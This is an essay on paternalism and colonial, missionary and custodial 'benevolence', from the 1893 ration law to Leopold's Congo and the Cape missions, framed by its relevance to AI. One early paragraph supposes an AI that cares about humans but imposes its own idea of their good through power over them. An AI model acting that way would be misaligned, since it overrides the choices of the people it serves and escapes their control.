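# Benevolence on the benefactor's terms: missions, residential schools and custodial institutions, and what they suggest about AI

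## What is the difference between kindness on the giver's terms and on the receiver's?

For several centuries, missionaries, colonial governments and the managers of asylums and children's homes took charge of other people's lives to improve them. Many sincerely wanted to help, but many also did grave harm, acting on their own idea of what was good for people who mostly could not refuse.

A simple example is a United States law of 1893, passed when the federal government was supplying food to Native American families. It let the Secretary of the Interior withhold rations, clothing and other payments from parents who refused or neglected to keep their children in school for a reasonable part of the year. Many of the schools were boarding schools far from home. *A Brief History of Indian Boarding Schools* describes officials using hunger in this way, so that parents had to choose between starving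 and sending their children away. The provisions remained in the U.S. Code, as *Regulations for withholding rations for nonattendance at schools* (2021), until December 2022, when Congress removed them through the *Repealing Existing Substandard Provisions Encouraging Conciliation with Tribes Act* (2022). According to the University of Saskatchewan, the Canadian government had done the same in March 1890, withholding rations from the Thunderchild and Sweet Grass reserves after people there refused to send their children to school, although it had a treaty duty to provide food when they needed it.

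Now compare two hungry families. One gets flour because it is hungry. The other gets the same flour provided the children go away to school. The flour is equally nourishing in both houses. But in the second case the giver has also decided what is good for the children, and is using the family's hunger to bring it about. (Where a treaty already promised the food, it's generous to call it a gift at all.)

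The *benefactor* is the person, church, state or system that gives help and has the power to decide its form. The *recipient* is the person or people the help is for. The two seldom meet as equals. Jane Addams, in *The Subtle Problem of Charity* (1899), thought that nothing in modern experience showed the lack of equality more clearly than the relation between them. Help is *on the benefactor's terms* when it follows the benefactor's idea of what is good for the recipient. It is *on the recipients' own terms* when it follows what they want and they can refuse it.

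Both halves of that last definition matter. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (2019), the philosopher Carl Fox imagines a man called Angus who wants to give up smoking. Every morning, his brother Malcolm goes round the local shops and buys all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand. The help is only half on Angus's terms, because Malcolm is serving a goal Angus has but never asked him or gave him a chance to refuse. What people want is the natural place to start, but it can be an unreliable guide, because a life with few options shapes people's wishes (philosophers call these adaptive preferences).

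The history falls into three groups of cases. Missionaries and colonial governments acted on the doctrine of the civilizing mission, which justified colonial rule on the grounds that it improved the religion, work, schooling and manners of the people ruled. Churches and states ran residential schools, called Indian boarding schools in the United States, to assimilate Indigenous children. In custodial institutions such as asylums and children's homes, staff cared for and controlled people who were not free to leave.

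Some writers on the risks of advanced AI take an interest in this history because an AI might value humans to some degree but act on its own idea of their good, with more power over them than any mission or colonial office ever had. People might hate the result even though the AI's kindness was real. This possibility is easy to miss because the familiar worry is an AI that doesn't value humans at all. The researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have disagreed about how much comfort to take from an AI that is slightly kind.

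### Paternalism, and the people Mill left out

The standard word for much of this is *paternalism*: interfering with someone's choices without their consent, for their own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry in the encyclopedia of record for the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, breaks the idea into three conditions. One person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something when:

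1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Acting without consent (condition 2) doesn't require overriding a refusal, because Y may not know what is going on. *Internal and External Paternalism* also counts acting with indifference to the person's values. That version fits the history well, since many benefactors never asked and so never overruled an objection.

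The word "only" in condition 3 causes more trouble. Taken strictly, it would exclude nearly every government that ever existed from the category, because a state that wants children in school usually wants other things too. Dworkin himself raises this doubt. Fox, following the philosopher John Kleinig, treats an act as paternalistic to the degree that concern for the recipient motivates it. This rule is more useful to historians because the motives they study are mixed.

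Paternalism is also narrower than help on the benefactor's terms, because it involves interference. A charity that ships blankets to people who would rather have seed follows its own idea of what is good for them, but it doesn't interfere with them, since they can refuse the blankets. In the cases that did the most damage, benefactors also had the power to impose their idea of what was good.

Dworkin's entry also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, and will make you wear a seatbelt if you care more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist thinks people can also be wrong about their ends, and will make you wear a motorcycle helmet even if you care more about feeling the wind in your hair than about safety. The civilizing mission was strong paternalism on a very large scale, because its agents thought that whole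 peoples had the wrong religion and the wrong way of life.

The most famous argument against forcing help on people comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle holds that society may use force or pressure against a member of a civilized community only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill allows others to argue with him, plead with him and try to persuade him, but not to compel him for his own good.

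Mill then excludes children from his principle of liberty, because others must protect them from their own actions. He also excludes societies he calls "backward", whose whole people he likens to a child still under age. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he writes, provided that the ruler aims at their improvement and the means actually achieve it. The exception ends once a people can improve through free discussion.

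Mill had spent his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India, and had left only the year before. His two provisos are weaker than they sound, because the ruler alone decides what counts as improvement, whether it has happened, and when the ruled have grown up enough to be argued with. It is odd that Mill didn't see this danger, because a few pages later he warns that the urge to impose one's own opinions on others is "hardly ever kept under restraint by anything but want of power".

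Nobody, Mill included, thinks a state needs a six-year-old's consent to teach the child to read. But the 1893 ration law put pressure on the parents, who were adults. Philosophers disagree about whether overruling a parent for a child's sake is paternalism towards the parent. On Seana Shiffrin's influential account, it is. Fox thinks it insults the parent but isn't paternalism, because the concern is for the child. A government that thought of the whole people as children could use the exclusion to skip this question and give the parents' objection no more weight than a pupil's.

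### Whether the benefactor cares, and whose idea of good counts

Arguments about this history often conflate two questions: whether the benefactors sincerely cared about the people they were helping, and whose standard of good they used. A benefactor, sincere or not, could use either their own standard or that of the people they were helping.

Help is sincere and on the recipient's own terms when, for example, two friends agree that if one of them is floundering, the other should step in. Fox points out that between such friends it might be callous to stand back. Stepping in doesn't offend anyone, because the person being helped agreed to it beforehand.

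George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, is a fair example of sincere help on the benefactor's terms. In the 1880s he built a model town outside Chicago for his workers, with sanitary houses, parks and a theatre. He seems to have started out honestly wanting to give them good surroundings, though he also expected the town to return at least 4 percent. He didn't ask them what they wanted, and he would not let them organize. In 1894, after wages fell and rents didn't, the workers went on strike. Pullman thought them ungrateful and maintained that there was nothing to arbitrate.

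Help can also suit the recipient when the helper has another motive. George Washington Plunkitt was a district boss in Tammany Hall, the political machine that dominated New York City around 1900. When a building in his district burned, he tried to get there as soon as the fire engines did. He found rooms for the families and bought them clothes without first investigating whether they deserved help, which might have taken a charity weeks. He said openly that this won votes.

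Help on the benefactor's terms can also be insincere. Fox mentions the many states that have restricted the liberty of minorities "for their own good" while showing little care for them. He calls this oppression rather than paternalism.

If you had just lost your home, you would probably have been better off with Plunkitt than with Pullman, because Plunkitt needed votes from the families he helped, not because he was the better man. They could vote for somebody else, so he had to find out what they wanted. Pullman's tenants had no such leverage until they went on strike. So private letters or years of personal sacrifice can be good evidence that a benefactor was sincere without showing whether the recipients got anything they would have chosen.

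### Error and insult

Philosophers have given two main explanations of what is wrong when a sincere benefactor uses his own standard and has the power to impose it.

One objection to kindness on the giver's terms is that the giver will get it wrong. This is the *error account*. A later chapter of *On Liberty* says that the most ordinary man or woman knows immeasurably more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to work from general presumptions, which may be false. Even when the presumptions are true, outsiders are likely to misapply them because they see the case only from outside. An official with one plan of schooling for hundreds of different communities is in this position.

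The error account is persuasive, but it rests on facts that could have been otherwise. If paternalism does more harm than good nine times in ten, a benefactor who can spot the tenth case should go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if nobody can reliably tell the good cases from the bad, it is better to have a rule against trying. That reply is reasonable, but it still depends on how well people can tell the cases apart. As Dworkin argued in an earlier article, *Paternalism*, an argument from consequences can establish a presumption against interference but not an absolute ban. A presumption leaves room for a benefactor who really does know more. A benefactor who wrongly believes he knows more will think it leaves room for him too, which is roughly what happened with Mill's exception.

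The *insult account* can be found in Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he takes up a remark he attributes to Immanuel Kant, that "Paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable". Berlin grants that paternalism need not be more oppressive than brutal tyranny. He calls it despotic because it insults people's conception of themselves as human beings who make their own lives according to their own purposes, which need not be rational or kind, and whom others ought to recognize as such. Berlin uses this to explain why a citizen of a newly independent Asian or African state may complain less about rude treatment from officials of his own nation than he did about a just and gentle administrator from outside. The error account can't explain the complaint about the outside administrator if he governed well.

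More recently, Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong have argued that the insult lies in a negative judgment, since the paternalist acts on the view that you can't run your own life as well as he can. David Enoch objects that nobody has a moral right to other people's good opinion, which seems correct. A doctor may privately think a patient foolish without wronging him, so long as she asks before she operates. She wrongs him when she acts on her opinion and takes over a decision that belongs to him.

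Fox also locates the insult in taking over someone's decision, which denies them what he calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent, whatever their talents. A burglar denies it as well, but Fox argues that the paternalist is less insulting because acting for someone's own sake at least admits that the person matters. Care therefore gives the paternalist a partial excuse when things go wrong. This is plausible, but Fox concedes that a well-meaning and badly misguided paternalist may commit a much worse offence than a callous person who does something trivial. He also says that moving from individuals to institutions raises problems he doesn't try to solve, and most of this history took place in institutions.

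One way to merge the two accounts is to count running your own life as part of what is good for you. Mill leans this way when he says that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". Then any help that overrides you also harms you in some way, and a benefactor who ignores that harm has made an error after all. But someone who thinks autonomy matters a little and someone who thinks it matters more than nearly anything else will disagree about whether the same well-run school helped its pupils, and no further facts about the pupils will settle it.

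A benefactor's task also depends on whether the problem is error or insult. He can reduce error by studying the recipients more closely, hiring better staff and measuring his results, but to avoid insult he has to ask them and accept a refusal. Suppose the schools behind the 1893 law had been excellent, and every child had come home healthy, well taught and glad to have gone. There would be little left to object to on the error account, but on the insult account officials would still have wronged the parents by threatening them with hunger to settle a question about their own children.

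## How did the civilizing mission define and deliver the good of colonized peoples?

The phrase "civilizing mission" comes from nineteenth-century France, but the reasoning behind it is at least three centuries older. The Spanish scholars, Franciscan friars, British evangelicals and French republicans who reasoned this way would have agreed about little else, but they all thought they already knew what colonized peoples needed. They therefore argued mostly about how much to preach and how much to compel.

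### Valladolid, 1550 to 1551

By 1550 Spaniards had spent half a century conquering the Americas and dividing the land into estates called encomiendas. War and disease had killed millions. Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, had scruples about this. He halted the conquests that April, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, and a panel met at Valladolid to hear two men argue over whether war against the Indigenous peoples was just. None of the judges came from those peoples. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, lists well-known theologians and members of the royal councils among the judges.

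Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, opened with a three-hour speech. He drew on his own dialogue *Democrates Alter*, long extracts of which appear in Columbia College's *The New World*. In the dialogue, a character called Democrates speaks for Sepúlveda, and a German called Leopold raises objections.

Democrates argues from Aristotle that people with better judgement are natural masters, people with worse judgement are natural slaves, and the arrangement is good for both. He says the Indigenous peoples are inferior to the Spanish "as children to adults", and that if people who ought to obey refuse, a war to make them obey is just. He also believes no benefit is greater than the Christian faith. He rules out compulsory baptism because belief can't be forced, but he thinks preachers can't do their work among people Spain doesn't yet govern, so conquest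 has to come first.

Leopold points out that the soldiers seem to want gold. Democrates replies that someone who approves of a prince's rule needn't approve of the sins of his officials.

Sepúlveda either dismisses evidence in favour of the people of Mexico or turns it against them. Democrates grants that they had cities, trade and kings who didn't inherit their thrones, but says this shows only that they aren't bears or monkeys. They obeyed their kings willingly, without soldiers standing over them, and he takes that as a sign that they were "born to slavery". He calls them cowards for running from Spanish troops and treats their refusal of Spanish rule as grounds for war. It is hard to think of anything they could have done that would have counted in their favour. Democrates does allow that an enlightened people who worshipped the true God by natural law alone would be safe from attack,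 but Spaniards would decide whether any such people existed.

He also has a rather good argument for leaving people alone, but he uses it only once. Leopold asks whether a foolish heir to the throne of Tunis should give way to a wiser brother. Democrates answers that ideally he should, but that a doctor will leave a patient in poor health if a purge might kill him. He drops this caution when he discusses Mexico, where Spanish rule was already killing people in enormous numbers.

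His opponent, Bartolomé de las Casas, was a Dominican friar who had arrived in the West Indies in 1502 and had taken up the Indigenous peoples' cause by 1514. He denied that they fitted Aristotle's description of natural slaves. According to History on Trial's *New Spain*, he also opposed forced conversion, and war as a punishment for breaking natural law. He wanted preaching to replace conquest, but he had no more doubt than Sepúlveda that everyone in the Americas ought to become Christian, so his idea of their good was still a benefactor's. However, he thought people should be able to hear the preaching and refuse it, which made a very large difference to those on the receiving end and is close to the arguing and pleading that Mill would later permit.

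The judges met again in the spring of 1551 and never gave a collective verdict. Las Casas kept the question under discussion at court, but the debate brought no tangible benefit to the people it was about.

### The missions of California

From 1769, Franciscan friars backed by the Spanish crown built a chain of 21 missions up the coast of California. Their method fell somewhere between what Las Casas and Sepúlveda had advocated, because people in principle chose to enter the missions but were not free to go home afterward.

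The friars offered food, religious teaching and training in farming and crafts. In return, baptized people had to live at the mission or under its authority, work in its fields and shops, and attend prayers, with bells marking the hours. At many missions the friars locked unmarried girls and women into a dormitory at night. Anyone who wanted to visit their home village needed permission, and soldiers went after those who stayed away too long. The friars thought of the baptized as their children and had runaways flogged.

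So a person's consent, where there was any, counted only once. Many may not have understood what they were agreeing to, since foreigners conducted the ceremony in a foreign language. Many also had few alternatives. Spanish livestock grazed on the wild plants whose seeds villagers ate, and epidemics broke up the villages, so a mission with stored grain could look like the least bad choice.

*Disease and Demographic Patterns at Santa Cruz Mission, Alta California* (Jackson, 1983) uses registers to trace the population of one of these missions. Missionaries at Santa Cruz baptized 2,321 Indigenous people between 1791 and 1846. Only 557 were babies born at the mission, about ten a year. The other 1,764, three-quarters of the total, came from outside. Epidemics, respiratory disease and dysentery killed people faster than births could replace them, so the population kept falling and the missionaries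 had to keep recruiting non-Christians. Baptisms alone would make Santa Cruz look like a growing community, but it survived by bringing in people from the surrounding area.

The friars grieved over the deaths, but they probably would not have called this a failure. They believed that baptism opened the way to heaven, so a child who died a week after baptism had received the most important thing anyone could give. An official who wanted healthy farmers could see from the burial register that the plan wasn't working, while a friar could read the same register as a record of many saved souls. Better information would not have settled the friar's disagreement with a mother who wanted her child alive.

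For the missions as a whole, the fullest evidence is a database that researchers at the Huntington Library in California spent eight years compiling from handwritten registers. It covers some 110,000 people between 1769 and 1850, according to IT World Canada, though that figure includes Spanish and Mexican settlers. According to the Early California Population Project's *Project Overview*, the burial records of one mission, Soledad, and all the sacramental records of another, San Luis Rey, are lost. Any count of deaths from the surviving burial books will therefore be too low. The registers can show when people entered a mission and when they died, but not why they came. The project's general editor, the historian Steven Hackel, told the History News Network that the history of these people can't "be caricatured". That seems right, and it applies both to the old picture of gentle padres and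 to any picture of mission residents as merely passive.

### The 1837 committee and its Protectors

The British case is in some ways the most uncomfortable of the four because the benefactors openly acknowledged the harm. In 1835 the House of Commons set up a select committee on the treatment of Indigenous peoples in and around British settlements. Its most prominent member was Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary campaign against colonial slavery. The House asked the committee how to secure justice for these peoples, spread civilization among them and lead them to the "voluntary reception" of Christianity. The aims of civilizing and converting them were therefore set before the committee heard any witnesses.

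The *Aborigines Report* of 1837 described contact with Europeans as a "source of many calamities" wherever missionaries were not at work. It said that native inhabitants had an "incontrovertible right to their own soil" and that the British had exterminated the natives of Newfoundland. It also noted that land in South Australia had sold for about a hundred thousand pounds in London before any settler arrived, and that the people living on it had received almost nothing.

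The committee found that Britain owed these people for their land, and proposed to compensate them with missionaries, schooling and protection. It thought that giving Australia back would now serve neither justice nor humanity. Nobody asked the people who had lost the land whether they would accept this form of compensation.

Some of the practical proposals were shrewd. The committee wanted governors, not settlers' legislatures, to be responsible for protection, because settlers were a party to the quarrel and would be judging their own case. It wanted to limit labour contracts to twelve months and stop employers from holding workers by means of debt. For Australia it recommended officials called Protectors, who would:

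- learn the local language and get to know the people personally;
- claim enough land for their support, and let them go on hunting for as long as they disliked farming;
- act as magistrate, do the work of a coroner when someone was killed, and arrange the defence of any Aboriginal person charged with a crime against settlers;
- draft a short temporary code of law for them, to last until "advancing knowledge and civilization" made it unnecessary;
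- report regularly to the government, so that nobody could again discover a people's decline only after it had disappeared.

A good Protector might have helped people whom settlers were shooting. But he answered to the governor, and under the scheme the people he protected could not appoint him, dismiss him or reject his code.

The committee also advised against making frequent treaties, because it thought two sides of such "entire disparity" couldn't make a fair bargain, since Europeans would write the terms and then find ways around them. The worry was well founded, but a treaty is one of the few instruments in which the weaker side's agreement counts for something, and the committee wanted fewer treaties and more guardianship. The Aborigines Protection Society, a group of sympathizers that reprinted the report with comments, objected that Africans and Native Americans could understand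 a treaty as well as anyone if someone stated it plainly. It granted that wicked men might abuse a treaty, but argued that without one they would do the same things more directly. The Society added that governors had long held the power the committee wanted to give them, and that governors in southern Africa had used it to take Xhosa land.

The committee's idea of kindness extended even to removing people from their land. In Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, the colonial government had moved nearly all the surviving Aboriginal people to Flinders Island after years of killing on both sides. The governor reported in 1834 that they had gone "with their own consent". The committee called the removal "an act of real mercy, though of apparent severity", reasoning that settlers would otherwise have killed them all. Most of the exiles died on the island. In 1847 the government took the last 47 back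 to Van Diemen's Land.

George Augustus Robinson, who had managed that removal, became Chief Protector when the British government set up a Protectorate in the Port Phillip District, now Victoria, in 1838. He had four assistants for a huge territory that sheep farmers were rapidly occupying. The government closed the Protectorate at the end of 1849. Later Australian laws kept the language of protection but imposed control. Victoria's 1869 act, for example, let officials regulate where Aboriginal people lived, what work they took and who had custody of their children.

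### Freedom and forced labour in French West Africa

In the 1880s, French republicans believed in the rights of man even as they were conquering a large part of Africa. The idea of a civilizing mission (*mission civilisatrice*) let them treat the conquest as a consequence of that belief, because they could say France was bringing others the liberty it had won in the Revolution.

Conklin (1997), in *A Mission to Civilize*, traces this idea through the governors general who ran French West Africa from Dakar between 1895 and 1930. The early ones took it seriously. In a review of the book, Watson (2000) lists four African institutions the policy was meant to eradicate: slavery, customary law, the power of chiefs and the native languages. Most people today would include only slavery on such a list. The French abolished slavery in theory in 1905. They also built ports, railways and a few schools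 and hospitals, though far fewer than they had planned.

Former slaves across colonial Africa mostly chose to work for themselves or their own communities, which their liberators had not expected (Fall and Roberts 2019, *Forced Labour*). Few wanted jobs in mines and plantations, where the pay was poor and the work dangerous. Fall and Roberts think that workers who went home were responding rationally to a bad situation. Colonial economists argued instead that an African worker wanted only enough money for a set target, such as his taxes or a bicycle, and would then quit, so higher wages would just make him quit sooner. Some workers did have such targets.

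Officials prescribed compulsory work as a cure for what they called laziness, and described the work as "educational". Conklin argues that by the 1920s administrators were using the language of civilization to justify forced labour, saying it taught a work ethic, though their predecessors had used the same language to attack slavery. This contradiction dated from the start of the conquest, when armies recruited some of their porters, mostly by coercion, from "liberty villages" that housed slaves the French had freed.

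The colonial authorities in Senegal described forced labour as a "don de civilisation", a gift of civilization, according to Konaté's (2020) review of Romain Tiquet's history of the practice. Under a code called the *indigénat*, officials could punish African subjects' minor infractions with labour. They also required chiefs to supply men and put army conscripts to work on roads. Hundreds of workers died or were injured. Others deserted, feigned illness, sabotaged the work or mutilated themselves to get out of it.

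Van Waijenburg (2018), in *Financing the African Colonial State*, put a minimum value on the unpaid labour that officials justified as education, and found that it was the largest single part of early colonial budgets in most of French Africa. What this implies about officials' motives is disputed, but they could not have ended the practice without losing much of their revenue.

African resistance changed French policy, but not in the way Africans wanted. When France tried to conscript large numbers of men during the First World War, revolts broke out in 1915 and 1916. The governors general responded by turning back to the chiefs, whom they had been trying to get rid of as feudal relics, and using them to maintain control. French officials had changed their account of what was good for West Africans to suit French needs, again without consulting West Africans.

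The African politician Blaise Diagne tried to hold France to its word. In 1914, the four old coastal towns of Senegal, whose residents had the right to choose a deputy, elected him to the French parliament. He worked hard to recruit soldiers, hoping that France would in return grant full citizenship, at least to educated Africans like himself. The government took the soldiers, but afterwards, Watson writes, it accepted very few applications for citizenship and created a new council in which chiefs controlled by the administration could outvote Diagne's supporters.

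In 1930 the International Labour Organization, founded after the First World War to improve working conditions, drew up a convention against forced labour. Colonial powers argued that any restriction would hinder their civilizing missions. Historians disagree about whether France signed. Watson says it refused, while Fall and Roberts say it signed and used the convention's exemption for military service as a loophole. France did not abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946.

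### What benefactors learned from a refusal

An episode in Upper Canada, now Ontario, shows how the reasoning in all four cases worked. A governor wanted the Indigenous people near the St Clair River to settle in one place, and offered to help. They thanked him for his good will but declined, saying that their gods might be angry if they abandoned their own ways. Later one group let him build a few houses, which they used now and then, as they did their own huts.

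The 1837 committee heard this story from a missionary society's secretary and concluded that these people needed Christianity first, because only religion would make them see what was desirable about a settled life. The refusal might have meant that they didn't much want houses, but the members had already decided what a good life was and could only take it as a sign that a stronger intervention was needed.

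That inference can be reasonable. People do turn down things they would later be glad of, and a teacher who gave up at the first sign of boredom wouldn't teach much. But the benefactors had no result in mind that would have shown them they were wrong. They took acceptance as a sign that the policy was working, and refusal as a sign that people were backward and needed more of it. Even deaths could fit this pattern. In an 1846 reply in the University of Newcastle's *1846 New South Wales*, a respondent explaining why the Aboriginal people of his district were dying out put "their own customs" first, ahead of drink and diseases caught from the white population.

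Help came with a demand to change, so people who wanted only part of it had to find a way to take that part, and many did. The Mississauga of the Credit River, also in Upper Canada, converted to Methodism in the 1820s. Peter Jones, a chief and missionary of Mississauga and Welsh descent, told the committee that converts then asked for oxen, men to show them how to run their farms, and schools so that their children could read the Bible. Another witness said that they no longer wanted the government's usual presents of trinkets and bright clothes, and had asked for twine to make fishing nets. They had accepted much of the benefactor's programme, and no doubt many believed in it sincerely, and they also knew which goods they needed in a country filling up with settlers.

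Missionaries could also be useful allies, up to a point. In 1834 the Xhosa chief Maqoma met a sympathetic visitor, one of the committee's witnesses, within sight of huts that colonial troops had set on fire. Maqoma asked how much his people were supposed to endure. The visitor advised him not to resist if the soldiers took the cattle, burned the homes or even shot his men, and to tell the new governor about it when he came. Maqoma replied that his people had been hearing such promises for fifteen years. He said he would try, but war broke out soon afterwards.

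The Mississauga most wanted secure title to their land at the Credit. They had done everything the civilizing mission asked of them by becoming sober Christian farmers. In 1838 Jones took a petition for the deeds to Queen Victoria, but they never received them, and in 1847 the community moved away.

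## Was colonial and missionary benevolence sincere, or a cover for self-interest?

People in the position of Maqoma or the Mississauga had good reason to wonder whether their benefactors were sincere. Historians disagree about whether they were. Some regard the talk of improvement as a cover for taking land and labour. Others think many benefactors, especially missionaries, meant what they said and suffered for it. A third group thinks the benefactors were sincere but still strengthened colonial power. Each view has good evidence, but the evidence tends to come from different people and places.

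### Leopold's Congo

Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique, famously argued in his *Discourse on Colonialism* that colonial benevolence was a cover for self-interest. He denied that colonization was evangelization, philanthropy, or an attempt to push back disease and tyranny. In *Between Colonizer and Colonized* (1955), an extract from the book, he writes that wherever the two sides meet face to face he sees "force, brutality, cruelty". Rosal's *Back to Cesaire* quotes another passage, in which he names the pirate, the wholesale grocer, the ship owner and the gold digger as the decisive actors. He did, however, call contact between civilizations an excellent thing.

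Leopold II of Belgium is a clear case of benevolence used as a cover for self-interest. In 1876 he sponsored the International African Association, whose declared purpose was to explore the Congo basin and work towards ending slavery there. According to Strickland's *Leopold II*, the unstated purpose was to annex the whole region, which Leopold called a "magnificent African cake".

Vandersmissen (2011), in *The king's most eloquent campaigner*, explains why Leopold needed the humanitarian language. He had wanted overseas possessions since the 1860s, but his ministers kept citing Belgium's neutrality as a reason to stay out. So he presented his project as an international one, sought wealthy partners across Europe, and combined its economic core with an ideal of civilization he had picked up from British philanthropists.

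By 1885 Leopold was sovereign of the Congo Free State, which he ran as a personal colony until 1908. When the price of rubber soared, he granted concessions to private companies. The economists Lowes and Montero describe how the companies, backed by the state's army and their own militias, forced people to collect rubber as a tax and violently punished those who missed their quotas. They cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Other estimates of the population's decline are far lower. Their paper *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* uses the concessions' arbitrary borders to isolate the long-run effect, and finds that the concessions left people less educated, poorer and less healthy.

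The cover convinced people for a long time. One older history, *The Founding of the Congo Independent State*, says that the promoters of the founding conference, including Leopold, seemed to have acted largely from "motives of humanity".

The humanitarian claim worked partly because many of the people who repeated it believed it. Emile de Laveleye, a liberal Belgian economist who wrote for leading reviews across Europe, argued in 1873 that any far-sighted state would refuse to acquire colonies. Three years later he joined Leopold's project. He seems to have thought that an international association would be better for Central Africa than France or Portugal, whose colonial monopolies and abuses disgusted him. He praised the project's noble intentions and disputed reports that Leopold's agent, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, was mistreating Africans. After a long correspondence with the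 palace, he also published legal arguments that the Association could use to claim sovereignty. In 1885 he still said that his objections to colonies didn't apply to the Association, because it sought no monopolies or privileges.

De Laveleye wasn't wholly innocent. In 1877 he wrote that a hundredth of the effort Britain had put into conquering India would be enough to found a larger and more productive empire in Central Africa, and he admired the strength of the local labourers. But he seems to have believed that trade would benefit everyone. He died in 1892, so nobody knows what he would have said about the rubber quotas. Emile Banning, another of Leopold's advisers, began to disobey him over the Congo in the early 1890s, and Leopold dropped him.

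Césaire's view doesn't require everybody to have been lying. He thought the most common curse was to be "the dupe in good faith of a collective hypocrisy". That leaves room for people like de Laveleye, honest admirers who can be very useful to a king with a plan.

The harm also did not depend entirely on Leopold. Belgium took over the Congo in 1908 and presented this as "moral reform", but *After Red Rubber* describes forced labour as routine between then and 1914. Edmund Morel, who had led the campaign against Leopold's rule, judged in 1919 that the transfer had brought "no change whatsoever".

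### John Philip at the Cape

The best evidence for sincerity comes from missionaries who fell out with settlers and officials. John Philip, who took charge of the London Missionary Society's stations in South Africa in 1819, fell out with many of both. Ross (1989), in *James Cropper, John Philip and the Researches in South Africa*, writes that Philip arrived as a convinced Tory, and that the Society chose him partly because it hoped a Tory would get on with the colonial government. But he soon clashed with the governor, Lord Charles Somerset, over freedom of the press, and later over the treatment of the Khoikhoi, the Indigenous herding people of the Cape.

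The Khoikhoi were legally free, but a code of 1809 required them to have a fixed home. Since they couldn't acquire land, most had to live and work on a white farmer's property unless a mission station took them in. Anyone away from home had to carry a pass written by a European, or face arrest and forced work for a nearby farmer. A proclamation of 1812 let farmers keep Khoikhoi children as bound workers from the age of eight to eighteen, supposedly to repay the cost of raising them, so parents had to stay or break up the family. A worker who complained to a magistrate might sit in jail for weeks or months until the case came up.

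Philip went to London to campaign against these laws and in 1828 published *Researches in South Africa* about them. He won over Thomas Fowell Buxton, who at first said the fight against slavery took all his energy. In a letter, Philip asked him whether abolition was meant to put freed slaves in the position of the "free" Khoikhoi. That July the House of Commons resolved that all the natives of South Africa should have the same freedom and protection as other free persons at the Cape. Two days later the Cape government, which could not yet have heard the news, passed Ordinance 50, which had much the same effect. Philip then pressed London to confirm it in a form that the colony could not amend or repeal by itself.

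His book caused an outcry at the Cape and led to an expensive libel suit against him. A bookseller's description, Maggs' *Researches in South Africa*, mentions a pamphlet asking supporters to contribute money for his relief, so he may not have paid the whole cost himself.

Majeke, in *The Role of the Missionaries in conquest*, gives a much more hostile account, in which the Khoikhoi were a pawn in a quarrel between middle-class liberals and an aristocratic governor. The timing gives this some support. Philip's dispute with Somerset began over the independence of the mission stations, and Philip himself wrote that his struggle "did not begin" with the rights of Indigenous people. (A short biography, DACB's *Philip, John (B)*, has him working to improve the legal standing of the Khoikhoi from the time he arrived.)

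Majeke also quotes a boast in the preface to Philip's book that missionaries were extending British interests, influence and empire. According to the preface, they made people depend on the colony by creating "artificial wants", meaning a taste for manufactured goods. Elsewhere Philip promised that if the Khoikhoi were free and fairly paid, their masters would get double the work. He added that the Khoikhoi would buy more British goods and pay taxes, and that farmers would have no cause to complain about a labour shortage.

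Philip wrote the book to persuade people in Britain, and appealing to their interests was likely to help, so these passages are less damning than they look. Ross thinks that some of Philip's emphasis on visible signs of progress was propaganda of this kind. Philip once remarked that Somerset judged whether a people were civilized by whether they used knives and forks. But Ross also thinks that Philip sincerely believed Christianity and civilization were inseparable. Philip had started work as a weaver at eleven and was managing a mill by twenty, and he thought the Khoikhoi should have the same chance to rise, with free labour, stone houses and books. Majeke's evidence is therefore better evidence of what Philip wanted for the Khoikhoi than of whether he cared about them.

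Majeke's claims about the results are better supported. Ordinance 50 gave the Khoikhoi legal equality and a formal right to buy land, but it kept a rule from the old labour laws that made a servant's breach of contract a crime. Few Khoikhoi could use the right to buy land, and as a people they remained landless. By 1835 Philip was more concerned with the colony's eastern frontier. When the abolitionist James Cropper offered that year to pay for a new edition of the book, Philip declined.

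### How sincere people served colonial power

In *Of Revelation and Revolution*, the anthropologists Comaroff and Comaroff (1991) study the British Protestant missions to the Southern Tswana, who lived inland from Philip's Cape. They think it is a mistake to ask whose side the missionaries were really on, because the question reduces a complicated history to a "crude calculus of interest and intention".

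Jean and John Comaroff take the missionaries' ideals seriously. The missionaries promised equality before the law and before God, and material comfort for all who earned it. But they could change how people dressed, farmed and prayed far more easily than what the colonial state did. The Tswana learned the habits of a society that then took their land and put them to work. In the abstract of their essay *Christianity and Colonialism in South Africa*, the Comaroffs write that the mission introduced a new world view but "could not deliver the world to go with it".

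In 1818 the London Missionary Society sent one of its Tswana stations a clock on which carved wooden British soldiers struck the hours. The Tswana took the figures for agents of a distant king who would put them in a "house of bondage". A missionary cut a piece off one to show them it was only painted wood. The Comaroffs report that this didn't reassure the Tswana, who concluded that his motives were far from disinterested. The Comaroffs think the Tswana were right about his motives and about what was coming, even though they had misunderstood the clock.

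The missionaries insisted on keeping religion and politics apart, but found it hard to do. When the Society's directors asked the Cape governor in 1815 to assist a mission to the Tswana, they added that he might welcome the information it gathered about remote nations. Charities usually appeal to the interests of officials whose permission they need, so this doesn't mean the directors cared any less about the Tswana, but they were offering to supply a colonial government with intelligence.

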